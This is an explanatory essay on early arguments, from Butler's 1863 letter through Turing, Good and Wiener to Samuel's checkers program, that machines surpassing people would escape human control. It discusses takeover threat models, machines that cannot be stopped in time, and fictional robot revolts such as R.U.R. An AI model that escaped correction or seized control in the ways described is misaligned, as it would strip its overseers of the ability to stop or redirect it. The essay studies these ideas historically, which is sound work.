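# Early arguments that superintelligent machines would escape human control, and whether AI researchers still accept them

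## What was claimed, and about which machines

Between the 1860s and about 1970, a few novelists, mathematicians and computer researchers argued that machines would become more intelligent than people, and that people could not then control them. Samuel Butler, an English author living in New Zealand, made this argument in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. The mathematician Alan Turing made it in 1951, when hardly any computers existed. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published his own warning, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in the journal *Science* in 1960. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called such a machine an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Later writers mostly use "superintelligent machine" to mean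 the same thing.

In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) surveyed writing about self-reproducing and evolving machines from the 1860s to the 1950s and found that its most prominent theme was the fear that machines would displace humankind. The writers who shared that fear disagreed about much else, including whether displacement would be bad.

### Four claims

The belief that machines will escape human control contains four claims, and a person can hold some of them without the others:

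1. Machines will surpass people in intelligence.
2. People will then lose control of the machines.
3. The result will be bad.
4. People should do something about it now.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop a machine whose actions matter to them. Takeover is the strongest form, in which machines decide human affairs.

A person could expect machines to outthink everybody by the end of the century, expect governments to lose any power to overrule them, and welcome both. She might think that governments have handled war and famine poorly, and that the machines are humanity's children and ought to inherit the world. She would agree with the most pessimistic forecaster about what will happen and disagree only about whether it is bad. Better evidence about computers would settle at most part of that disagreement, because the rest is about values.

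In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), which Taylor and Dorin summarise, invaders from another solar system are about to wipe out humanity, and the last two survivors console themselves that the machines, "the children of men", will go on. Butler thought people would probably be "better off" as the domestic animals of kindly machines, but in the same letter he called for "war to the death" against every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a calculation that Good made in 1970. Good assigned a value of zero to a world in which machines had taken over, people had died out and the machines were not conscious. He ranked that above many human societies, which he valued below zero because most people in them had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

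Turing saw something to dread in machines surpassing humans even if the machines stayed obedient. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 remark in which he supposed that people might keep a thinking machine subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." Wiener argued that people could lose control long before machines surpassed them in intelligence, because a machine no cleverer than its owner can act so fast that the owner understands what it is doing only after it has finished.

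The claim that people should act now depends heavily on when the machines are expected to arrive. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), a sceptical article, points out that Turing called the prospect of such machines "remote" though "not astronomically remote", and thought that if they came at all, they would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. A reader who expected them near the end of that period could accept the rest of the argument and still see no need to act this decade.

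People who took the danger seriously also disagreed about what to do. In his letter, Butler recommended destroying all machinery. Good, in 1970, wanted somebody to start an association to consider the matter, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Wiener ended his 1960 article by asking only that scientists use their full imagination to examine where their new powers might lead. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1988, conceded that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but recommended building them anyway, because he thought a more capable culture would have a better chance against plagues and asteroids.

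### Unemployment, misuse and rebellion

Three other worries about machines appear in the same books as loss of control, sometimes on the same page. A fairly good way to tell them apart from loss of control is to ask whether somebody could still stop the machine if they wanted to.

Machines can cause unemployment while remaining under human control. A mill owner who replaces weavers with looms has perfect control of the looms, and the weavers' complaint is against the owner. George Eliot raised the prospect of mass unemployment in 1879, in a chapter on self-reproducing machines. Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for factory workers who do purely repetitive tasks. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected machines to cause unemployment and, by helping to eliminate disease, overpopulation. He treated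 both as side effects and expected the machines to suggest remedies. In the same volume, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge followed Good's essay with a short proposal. He wrote that being unemployed is a harder job than most, and that society should pay for it so well that people would give up half their income to get work.

Turing's version of the worry is closer to loss of control. Gonçalves (2024) writes in *Passed the Turing Test* that most computer pioneers paid no attention to the people whose work their machines were about to take over. When the physicist Douglas Hartree assured the public that computers would automate only "labor" and never "thought", Turing replied that "the masters" were liable to be replaced as well as "the servants". If machines replace the people who give orders, and not just clerks, the concern is who controls the machines as well as who loses a wage.

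Misuse means people harming others with machines that remain under their control. According to Gonçalves, Turing also worried about what a few owners might do with intelligent machines. Misuse can turn into loss of control, as in Philip K. Dick's story *Second Variety* (1953), where Western forces build killer robots to win a war, leave them to reproduce unattended because they have become too dangerous to approach, and end up facing models that no human designed.

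Rebellion is the version of machines escaping control that most people know from plays and films. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", a scientist experiments with making the robots more human by adding pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise against them. The plot depends on the robots' resentment, but the arguments of Wiener and Good do not require machines to resent anyone. Wiener compared the machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales, where a broom goes on fetching water because an apprentice told it to and does not know the word to stop it. Doubting that a computer could be angry is therefore not an objection to Wiener's argument.

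### Computing before 1970

Nobody who wrote about these dangers had seen a machine of the kind they described. Butler knew the engines of the industrial revolution. Electronic computers did not exist until the 1940s, and before then a "computer" was a person, more often than not a woman, who did calculations for a living. The first electronic machines were awkward to program. Operators of the American ENIAC had to set switches and plug in cables to give it a new problem.

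The stored-program computer removed that difficulty. It keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on, so changing the task means loading a new program, and a running program can alter its own instructions. The first electronic computer of this kind, the Manchester "Baby", ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Its memory held 1,024 bits, enough for about 128 letters of text. Cambridge University had EDSAC working by May 1949, with 3,000 valves and, at first, only minutes between breakdowns. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes EDSAC's designer, Maurice Wilkes, telling radio listeners in June 1951 that one could count the working electronic computers "on the fingers of one hand", and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge. Turing was then predicting that machines with a store of about 10<sup>9</sup> units would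 pass for human in conversation by the end of the century. The main memory of the Manchester computer he worked with was nearer 10<sup>3</sup>, about a millionth of that.

Speakers in the same radio series disagreed on a point that bears directly on control. Ada Lovelace, the Victorian mathematician, had written that an earlier calculating machine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and people commonly took her to mean that it could do nothing else. Hartree agreed with that reading. The mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because even a program of moderate length can become so tangled that its author cannot predict its course. Turing rejected the reading, saying that a machine does only what we order but that we need not know the consequences of our orders. If he was right, a machine could surprise its owner even while obeying perfectly, whereas Hartree's view leaves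 the owner little to fear beyond his own mistakes in writing instructions.

Writers making the argument soon had real programs to cite. Wiener reported that by 1960 learning machines (machines that change how they choose actions based on experience) could beat the person who had programmed them at draughts after ten to twenty hours of practice, though they were clumsy at finishing off a won game. At chess they were fair amateurs. Good mentioned programs that proved elementary theorems, and admired one proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The program only had to show that the triangle is congruent to its mirror image. Good thought some of these proofs were better than any the programmers would have come up with, but admitted that machines had so far produced little really original thought.

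The field got its name in August 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956, working from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They expected a significant advance on at least one of the problems that summer. They thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines' capacity, more than the capacity itself. Their seven topics included self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in, but not how to keep such a machine under control.

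### Who counts as an AI researcher

Some of the best-known warnings came from people whom nobody at the time would have called AI researchers, and the label did not exist before 1955. Excluding Turing and Good because they were mathematicians would also exclude most of the field's founders. The Dartmouth proposal described Claude Shannon as a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, John McCarthy as an assistant professor of mathematics and Marvin Minsky as a junior fellow in mathematics and neurology. The fourth proposer, Nathaniel Rochester, managed information research at IBM.

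A better test of who counts as an AI researcher is the work they did. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes Minsky's later definition of AI as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by men". By that definition, an AI researcher is someone who tried to build such machines or worked on the theory of how to build them, whatever they called it. Turing clearly qualifies, because he designed the programming system of the Manchester computer and spent years arguing for research on machines that learn. Good also qualifies, though on weaker evidence. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, as History of Information notes in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, and wrote a paper for IBM in 1959 on perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural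 network.

Wiener is hard to classify as either an AI researcher or an outsider. He was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and cybernetics grew out of his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. He understood learning machines well and wrote about them at length. But the founders of AI kept their distance from him. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a "guru" or argue with him. Popular accounts tend to ignore this separation, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* uses its title to describe Wiener. It seems more accurate to place him near the field than in it. He does belong to the early generation in the wider sense of everyone who worked on computing, cybernetics or AI before about 1970. Butler,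 Eliot and Čapek belong to neither the field nor that wider generation.

Whether Wiener is counted as an AI researcher noticeably changes the share of early warnings that came from inside the field, because so few people were writing about the danger in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Whose belief persisted

People who say that the belief has lasted may mean that the same individuals kept holding it. Good is the natural example, but the fact that he returned to the subject in 1959, 1962, 1965, 1970 and 1982 does not show that he held one position throughout. In 1959 he thought the outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and in 1962 he called the machines "cheap at the price" and proposed putting a single one under the control of the United Nations. Anyone who says he kept the belief therefore has to specify which of the four claims he kept.

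They may mean instead that his generation held it, but a few famous quotations cannot establish that, because the majority who said nothing count too. The person who posted the forum question *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks?* had the opposite impression, that researchers from the 1940s to the 1980s cared remarkably little. One commenter suggested that risk took up about the same share of the literature then as now, but that the whole literature was roughly a thousand times smaller. The commenter gave no figures, but was right that a handful of warnings can't show how common the worry was unless we also know how large the field was.

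Or they may mean that the field accepts it today. This depends on what current researchers believe, whether or not Turing's contemporaries changed their minds. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google to speak openly about the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with him, published an essay later that month on how "rogue AIs" might arise. *Will AI kill everyone?*, by jai, collects their statements. Both men began their research careers after 1970, so their alarm is evidence about the later field, not about whether anyone in Good's generation kept the belief.

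## The argument that machines will succeed humans, from Butler to Turing

Butler reached his conclusion by treating machines as a new kingdom of life. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he applied Darwin's ideas to levers, watches and steam engines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, the newspaper letter in which he called for war on machines. He expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where it became the three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". The novel's narrator finds a hidden country whose people have given up most of their machinery and are horrified by his pocket watch. The three chapters quote an old treatise in which one of the country's philosophers argued that the machines had to be given up.

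Butler never laid the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines improve by selection, because people keep and copy the useful ones and drop the rest.
2. They improve much faster than plants and animals do.
3. People depend on machines more every year, and more people spend their working lives tending them.
4. Supremacy over the world will therefore pass from people to machines.

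In the 1863 letter, Butler called the last step "simply a question of time". Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the letter in full.

### Selection, speed and dependence

Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. The American botanist Asa Gray had already made the reverse comparison in 1860, using changes in technology to explain Darwin to magazine readers. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's 2020 book on self-reproducing machines, quotes his example, in which sailors fit a new rudder to an old boat, keep the best boats for each use, and let the intermediate kinds disappear. The example is a fairly good description of how technology changes.

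If buyers choose which machines multiply, selection favours machines that serve buyers, which is a problem for Butler's argument. Farmers who breed from their most obedient dogs for a thousand generations end up with obedient dogs. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, counts Darwin's own blurring of natural and artificial selection among the targets of Butler's satire. The distinction is important here because a breeder can refuse to breed from an animal he dislikes.

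Butler's best reply is that people want machines that need less attention, so they keep adding what he called "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would become for machines what intellect had been for people. A governor that holds a steam engine at a steady speed saves the owner trouble but also takes a small decision away from him. Buyers who only want less trouble could therefore select for more independent machines without intending to.

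To support the second premise, Butler compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. In *Erewhon* he added numbers. He asked readers to suppose that conscious beings had existed for twenty million years, to consider how far machines had advanced in the last thousand, and to imagine what they might become if the world lasted another twenty million. Rapid early progress does not guarantee that the pace will last, but the argument has a more serious problem. Machines improved between 1763 and 1863 because people redesigned them, so the comparison is between people with their machines and animals such as horses and molluscs, rather than between machines and people. The engines had also become stronger, smaller and more exact over that time, but not more intelligent.

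Butler needed a separate argument to get from strong machines to machines with minds. The treatise in *Erewhon* argues that somebody ignorant of science who saw the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have said that nothing conscious could ever come out of it, and would have been wrong. The treatise concludes that even though machines have little consciousness now, they could develop more, since a mollusc doesn't have much either. Atmore calls this scientific heresy, on the ground that it denies that nature works the same way at all times. That seems too harsh, because things can appear for the first time under laws that have never changed. But the argument shows only that nobody can rule out machine minds, not that they will eventually appear.

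Machines may also not need consciousness to succeed humans. George Eliot, in the 1879 chapter on self-reproducing machines, imagined successors that supply and repair themselves, do everything people do, and remain "blind and deaf as the inmost rock". Her narrator suspects that they would do better without the "fussy accompaniment" of consciousness. If she was right, Butler did not need his examples of the cooling earth and the mollusc, and could have asked only whether machines would come to choose their actions well.

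Butler's strongest premise is that people depend on machines. He described the stoker as a cook for his engine, and counted the colliers, coal merchants, drivers of coal trains and crews of coal ships as its servants. Steam had allowed the population to grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. He thought people would be extinct in six weeks without machines of any kind.

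People can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they depend on wheat. Butler also admitted in his 1863 letter that the machines would be "as badly off or even worse" if humankind disappeared. But people who depend on machines lose the option to stop using them, and Butler ended the letter on this point. He said that anyone who answers that people cannot now destroy their machines has proved that "the mischief is already done".

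Butler's ending treats dependence on machines as loss of control over them. He showed only that people could not do without machines in general, which is compatible with complete control over each machine. A city that cannot live without trains can still scrap any locomotive it owns, alter the design, or fire the driver.

### The objection that machines do not breed

In 1863 Butler anticipated the objection that machines such as steam engines cannot evolve by natural selection because they do not reproduce, but he could not settle on an answer. He said that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he wrote that machines might develop reproductive organs, although "the days of flirtation, courtship, and matrimony appear to be very remote".

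By 1872 Butler had a better answer, that machines can reproduce without reproductive organs of their own. Some plants cannot reproduce without bees, and only certain ants in a colony breed, yet people still say that plants and ants reproduce. Nearly every machine is made by other machines. Each part of a steam engine has its own "special breeders", and another department of the system assembles the parts. On this view, the steam engine's reproductive system is all of industry, including the people who work in it.

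This is a good answer to the objection that machines cannot evolve because they cannot reproduce. (John von Neumann developed a rigorous theory of how a machine might build a copy of itself only in the late 1940s.) It supports the conclusion that machines will rule less well. Bees don't know what they do for flowers and could not agree to stop, but engineers could agree to stop building machines. As long as machines need people to reproduce, people can refuse, and Butler has to explain why they never would.

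Butler attributed this to self-interest. In a passage from *Erewhon* that Taylor and Dorin quote, he wrote that man "at present believes that his interest lies in that direction" and so spends an incalculable amount of labour on making machines breed better. Owners improve their machines because they profit from it, whatever the final result for everybody. This motive is psychologically plausible, but it means the takeover depends on people continuing to improve machines, and the Erewhonians chose not to.

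### Machines as limbs, and whether Butler meant it

Butler also wrote the best early reply to his own argument. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, which The Press published in July 1865, he wrote that "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, was wrong to treat machines as creatures. He now argued that machines are extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick lengthened its arm, and people have been adding to their bodies ever since. Butler counted an umbrella as an organ and a pocket-book as a place where a man keeps his memory. He called a train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once.

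If that is right, machines cannot take over from people, because the two are not separate. The comparison of speeds in the second premise would also fail, since every improvement in machines would be an improvement in people. The remaining danger is inequality. Butler wrote, half joking, that the rich and the poor differed in physical organisation more than any two races did, and that the Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen.

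The reply that machines are limbs works well for umbrellas. A limb goes where its owner wants, and the only tools Butler knew were like that or close to it. The more a machine chooses its own actions, the less the description fits. In *Erewhon*, a second philosopher, who calls man a "machinate mammal", makes the same objection to the treatise, but the Erewhonians still go on to live without their machines.

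Butler later denied that he had meant any of it. In a letter to Darwin six weeks after *Erewhon* appeared (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he called the idea that machines would supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He said that he had developed it "for mere fun" and then put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can defend nonsense. His real target was a 1736 book in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by analogy with nature. Samuel Butler hinted at this target in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he wrote of a "specious misuse of analogy".

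Butler had reasons to play the theory down in the letter. Reviewers had accused him of mocking Darwin, whom he admired, and he was writing to apologize. He had also kept returning to the idea for nine years, which suggests that it was more than a joke. But his 1901 preface supports what he said in the letter. In it he recalled a second article, apparently *Lucubratio Ebria*, that looked at machines "from a different point of view". He said that this article had led him to a theory of life that he still thought quite sound, but he made no such claim for the first.

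Butler may never have been worried about machines, which makes his 1863 letter weaker evidence of early concern but doesn't affect whether its premises are true. TechSpot reported that in January 2025 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had shared the letter as proof that the question of pausing AI was over 161 years old. The question is that old, and Butler was the first to raise it. Pessimists Archive wrongly introduces the letter as a prediction of "hostile creatures". Butler's machines feel no jealousy or avarice, and they look after people about as well as people look after horses.

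### Forster, Čapek, Bernal and Campbell

Over the next seventy years, most writers who took up the idea wrote fiction. A story cannot support a premise, because its author decides what happens, but it can reveal a step that an argument has skipped. Taylor and Dorin describe many of these stories.

E. M. Forster, who acknowledged a debt to Butler, developed the premise about dependence in *The Machine Stops* (1909). In the story, people live underground in private rooms, exchanging ideas and growing feeble, while a worldwide Machine meets their every bodily need. A "mending apparatus" repairs the rest of the Machine, but eventually it falls into disrepair, and civilisation collapses. Forster added the idea that people can lose control of a machine without anything seizing power or wanting to, if they keep relying on it after they have become too weak to live without it.

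Čapek's *R.U.R.* tests Butler's remark about reproduction. The robots do most of the work in the factory, including making more robots, but the formula for their living material is kept in a safe. When the robots rise and surround the building, the people inside have only the formula to bargain with, since without it the robots will die out. Taylor and Dorin found no other author in their survey who dealt seriously with human control over the machines' reproduction. In the play this control is a poor safeguard, because withholding the formula prevents a new generation of robots but doesn't stop the ones already surrounding the building. Čapek added the revolt, since Butler's philosopher had expressly denied that there would ever be "such a clashing of desires between man and the machines" as to make them fight.

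*The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), by J. D. Bernal, a pioneer in the study of crystal structure, is a reasoned forecast. He expected people to gradually replace their body parts with synthetic ones and leave the earth for hollow globes ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. The globes would build more globes and compete for sunlight and asteroids, so selection would act on them as it does on plants. He wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and that mechanical man was the true continuation of evolution.

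This extends the argument about limbs to the whole body, and it changes what succession means, because people who turn into the machines have not been conquered by them. Bernal recognized that some people might refuse, and that the species might split into one race that followed nature and another that followed technology. The first race would then face something like Butler's problem. Bernal was also confident that people would keep artificial life as a helper and would not let it "evolve freely except for experimental purposes". Butler's philosopher doubted this, and Bernal gives no reason for his confidence in the passages Taylor and Dorin quote.

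The idea that machines could improve themselves entered the argument through American magazines. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), the machines no longer need people to service them and can design their own offspring. In Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, the machines respond to the alien invasion by designing a more intelligent machine, which leads to another, and so on until the last one drives the invaders off. A character says that machine evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights", while flesh needs thousands of years for a single step.

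In Butler's scheme, machines needed people to breed them, which gave people a veto. People lose that veto if a machine can design its own successor. Campbell's plot requires machines that can do this, but he gave no reason to think a machine could.

Three years later he wrote a gloomier story about the same ability, *The Machine* (1935), in which a human-like race builds a thinking machine and sets it to make better versions of itself. The improved machine looks after them so completely that they lose their intelligence and their manners, and worship it. It then decides that it is harming them and leaves the planet. By then the machine has complete control, and the people regain some of it only because the machine chooses to leave.

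Neither the novelists nor Bernal built machines for a living. Taylor and Dorin, who searched mainly in English, name no engineer of the period who defended the idea. This is weak evidence, since an engineer might have defended it in a trade journal they didn't read, but it suggests that the argument had little following among people who knew how machines worked.

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came closest to a design in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the machine he imagined, in which a light band joins any two wheels that turn at the same moment. The band tightens each time they turn together, until turning one wheel is enough to turn the other. The machine has then, in effect, learned to connect two things. It could also learn from good and bad results, and make others like itself with small variations for natural selection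 to act on. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind was mechanical, and he drew no warning from the idea. The talk was not published until 1994, so Turing almost certainly never saw it.

### Turing's version

Turing was fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and his mother thought it had possibly set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. He listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. A year later, Turing (1951) gave a new argument for Butler's conclusion in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme.

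Most of the talk is about how a machine could learn. Turing began with the common claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you", which he attributed to people's experience of machines that repeat one job without error. He thought freedom from error was the wrong thing to look for. Mathematicians make mistakes, and he believed this was unavoidable if they were sometimes to find an entirely new method. A thinking machine would make mistakes too, and the test was whether it could correct itself or be argued out of them.

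He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. The machine would keep a chronological list of everything anyone had said to it, everything it had said, and every move it had made at chess, Go or bridge. It would also keep indexes to the list, for example of words or of patterns on a Go board. To make a choice, it would look up the features of the present situation, find what it had chosen in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and choose accordingly.

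If the precedents disagree, the machine can start with a crude rule such as a majority vote. At a late stage, it might study its own record and work out a better rule.

Turing proposed that a schoolmaster teach the machine "good" and "bad" with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to treat other things as good or bad if they regularly accompanied the keys. The schoolmaster's anger might become so ominous to it that he no longer had to "apply the cane". Turing also wanted a tape of random digits to settle some of the machine's choices, so that experience would not completely determine its behaviour. An experimenter could fake the digits to force choices in a promising direction. If he forced ten two-way choices, about one unforced machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same choices by luck and develop at least as far.

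The argument about control takes up only the last few sentences of Turing's talk. He asked his listeners to assume that such machines are possible. Once they had started to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could make one another cleverer by talking. He therefore expected them to "take control" at some stage, as the treatise in Butler's novel had predicted.

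Turing had written in 1948 that a person's education may take twenty years or more, which death then wipes out. A machine could keep what it had learned and add to it indefinitely. But human knowledge also builds up, because books outlive their authors, so the machine's advantage is that it need not repeat the twenty years of education. Conversation helps people as much as it would help machines, and Turing held in the same report that an isolated man develops no intellectual power at all. Both considerations favour the machines, but neither shows by how much, so Turing's "not long" for machines to pull ahead is a guess. The draughts programs that later learned to beat their own programmer gave it a little support, since they showed that this was possible in at least one narrow game.

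Turing gave even less support for the step from greater intelligence to control, writing only "therefore" and referring to *Erewhon*. If he meant the reference literally, the mechanism is growing dependence. In the novel, bondage steals upon people "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches" as they rely on machines for more and more. His 1947 warning to "the masters" fits this, because he expected a computer to take over any technique once it had become routine. On this reading, machines would gain control because people had delegated it to them, whether or not any machine wanted it.

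This is a reconstruction, however, because Turing never spelled out the argument. In the schoolroom his talk describes, people have two means of control. The schoolmaster has the keys, and a mechanic may return the machine to an earlier state if he suspects it has gone wrong. Turing did not explain how people would lose either. He mentioned the possibility of cutting the power only briefly, in another talk.

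In Butler's account, machines improve through selection and reproduction. An individual engine never improves, but people design a better one to replace it. Turing's machine improves during its own lifetime by learning, so it no longer matters whether machines can reproduce. In 1950 Turing himself drew the comparison with evolution, matching the machine's initial structure to heredity, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster, since survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages".

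The change also fixes the weakness in Butler's second premise. Butler could point only to machines that had become stronger and more precise, but Turing described one that gets better at choosing, which is the ability that matters for supremacy. The reply about limbs is also weaker against such a machine because, unlike an umbrella, it has experiences of its own to learn from.

Turing also barred the schoolmaster from knowing in detail how the machine worked, a rule he mentioned only as a matter of procedure. A teacher with that knowledge could arrange the lessons to build in the answers, which would be cheating. So unlike Butler's engineers, who knew what they had made, the person who brings up Turing's machine knows it only by how it behaves.

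### Whether Turing was joking

Denis Williams, a mathematician who had known Turing at Cambridge, wrote that "with him jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Commentators have disagreed about how to read Turing's 1951 talks. Jack Copeland, who edited a large collection of Turing's papers in 2004, dismissed the ending about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". *Mocking AI Panic* describes Turing's attitude as gentle mockery, though with a serious edge.

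The 2018 essay *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, published by Oxford University Press, goes further and reads Turing as satirising both optimists and pessimists. Newspapers in the late 1940s and early 1950s had warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and had presented a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. On this reading, Turing's undying machines that sharpen their wits by talking are a parody of such stories, and he mentions *Erewhon* to signal this to his audience. The essay adds that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote".

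Turing did use the word, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. But the Oxford University Press essay quotes only that word. He qualified it at once and ended the sentence by saying that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". Just before that, he said that people no longer worry about being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and that "this new danger is much closer".

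The essay also treats the reference to *Erewhon* as the sign that the remark about pigs and rats is ironic, but the reference and the remark come from different talks. Mentioning Butler doesn't prove that Turing was joking, since Turing had cited the same chapters in a philosophy journal the year before.

The essay's case for calm rested partly on Turing's 1952 forecast that a computer would need at least a hundred years to pass his test. In 2018 the essay found no reason, given the progress so far, to doubt this forecast. But six years later Gonçalves titled an article *Passed the Turing Test*.

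Gonçalves reads Turing's irony as satire aimed at intellectuals in comfortable positions, who were happy to see machines replace clerks but insisted that no machine could replace intellectuals. The best evidence is how often Turing returned to the theme between 1947 and 1951, which suggests that he meant it seriously. He raised it in the 1947 lecture. In the 1948 report, the first objection to thinking machines that he listed was an unwillingness to admit that people could have rivals in intellectual power. In the 1950 paper, he described the "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be "too dreadful", and remarked that intellectual people probably feel it most strongly. He repeated the point in his two talks of 1951.

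Gonçalves makes a stronger case that Turing was serious than that his target was intellectuals. The 1951 talk does tease intellectuals who fear for their jobs, telling them they will have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. But in the sentences that follow, Turing writes that the machines will outstrip "our" feeble powers, which includes everybody, and in the other broadcast he says the whole species ought to feel humbled. Gonçalves also thinks Turing hoped that machines brought up by private owners would spread power more evenly through society. If so, Turing did not mention that hope in the 1951 talk, which ends with the machines in charge.

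Turing seems to have enjoyed alarming people with a prospect he considered possible, probably far off, and not obviously catastrophic. He never called for the work to stop. He ended the 1950 paper by hoping that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field. In the 1951 talk he expected "great opposition" to building them, unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since the days of Galileo, which implicitly compared the opponents to the Inquisition.

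## Wiener's argument from speed and badly stated purposes, and Samuel's reply

Turing gave his schoolmaster two keys for training the machine but never explained how the schoolmaster would lose control of it. Wiener offered an explanation in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which became his *Science* article the following May. On his account, the schoolmaster can lose control while he still has the keys, because the machine may finish what it is doing before he realises that he should have pressed one.

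Wiener started from a belief he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always stay under human control, open to interference at any moment, and they dismissed Butler's prediction on that ground. Wiener rejected the belief entirely. Butler's engines had only power, he wrote, whereas the new machines also did a certain amount of thinking and communicating. His own argument runs roughly like this:

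1. Machines that learn come to act in ways that their makers did not foresee and do not yet understand.
2. They act faster than people can follow.
3. To stop a machine in time, people must know that it needs stopping, as well as having the means to stop it.
4. People therefore cannot count on correcting such a machine once it is running, so the purpose they give it at the start has to be the one they really want.

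He added that people are bad at saying what they want, and concluded that we should expect disasters.

Wiener's argument requires only a machine that is quick, hard to understand and set to slightly the wrong task. The machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people, and Wiener thought that for a long time there would always be some level of thinking at which the brain was better.

### How Samuel's checkers program learned

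Wiener's main evidence that machines exceed their makers' understanding was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM. By 1955 Samuel had a version that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

Samuel described the program in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. It looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and scored each position it might reach. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and picked the move that led to the best score. It could not work through every possible game, which Samuel estimated would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries even at three moves per billionth of a second.

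The program scored a position by measuring several of its features, multiplying each measurement by a weight that represented the feature's importance, and adding up the results. It learned by changing the weights.

For example, suppose a simplified version of the program scores each move on two features: the pieces it gains and the mobility it gains, meaning the number of extra squares the program's pieces can move to. The program starts with a weight of 4 for pieces and 1 for mobility, and experience shifts these to 3 and 2.

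| Move | What it gains | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One piece | 4 | 3 |
| B | Two units of mobility | 2 | 4 |

The program used to choose A and now chooses B, although nobody programmed it to make that switch. Samuel, however, never let his own program alter the weight on pieces. With that weight fixed at 4, the program would switch to B once the weight on mobility rose above 2.

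The program decided which weights to change by comparing the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the present one. If the new score was higher, the features that had raised the earlier score probably deserved more weight, and those that had lowered it less. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the count of pieces. The program used 16 at a time and moved any that repeatedly came last to the back of a reserve list.

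It could also practise against itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost several times, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights to get it unstuck.

In the first test of 28 games, the program played the first seven extremely badly. By the last seven, people described it as a better-than-average player. At least twenty different features had held the largest weight at some point. In a second series, many features started with the wrong sign, so the program counted advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. It detected this after 13 or 14 games.

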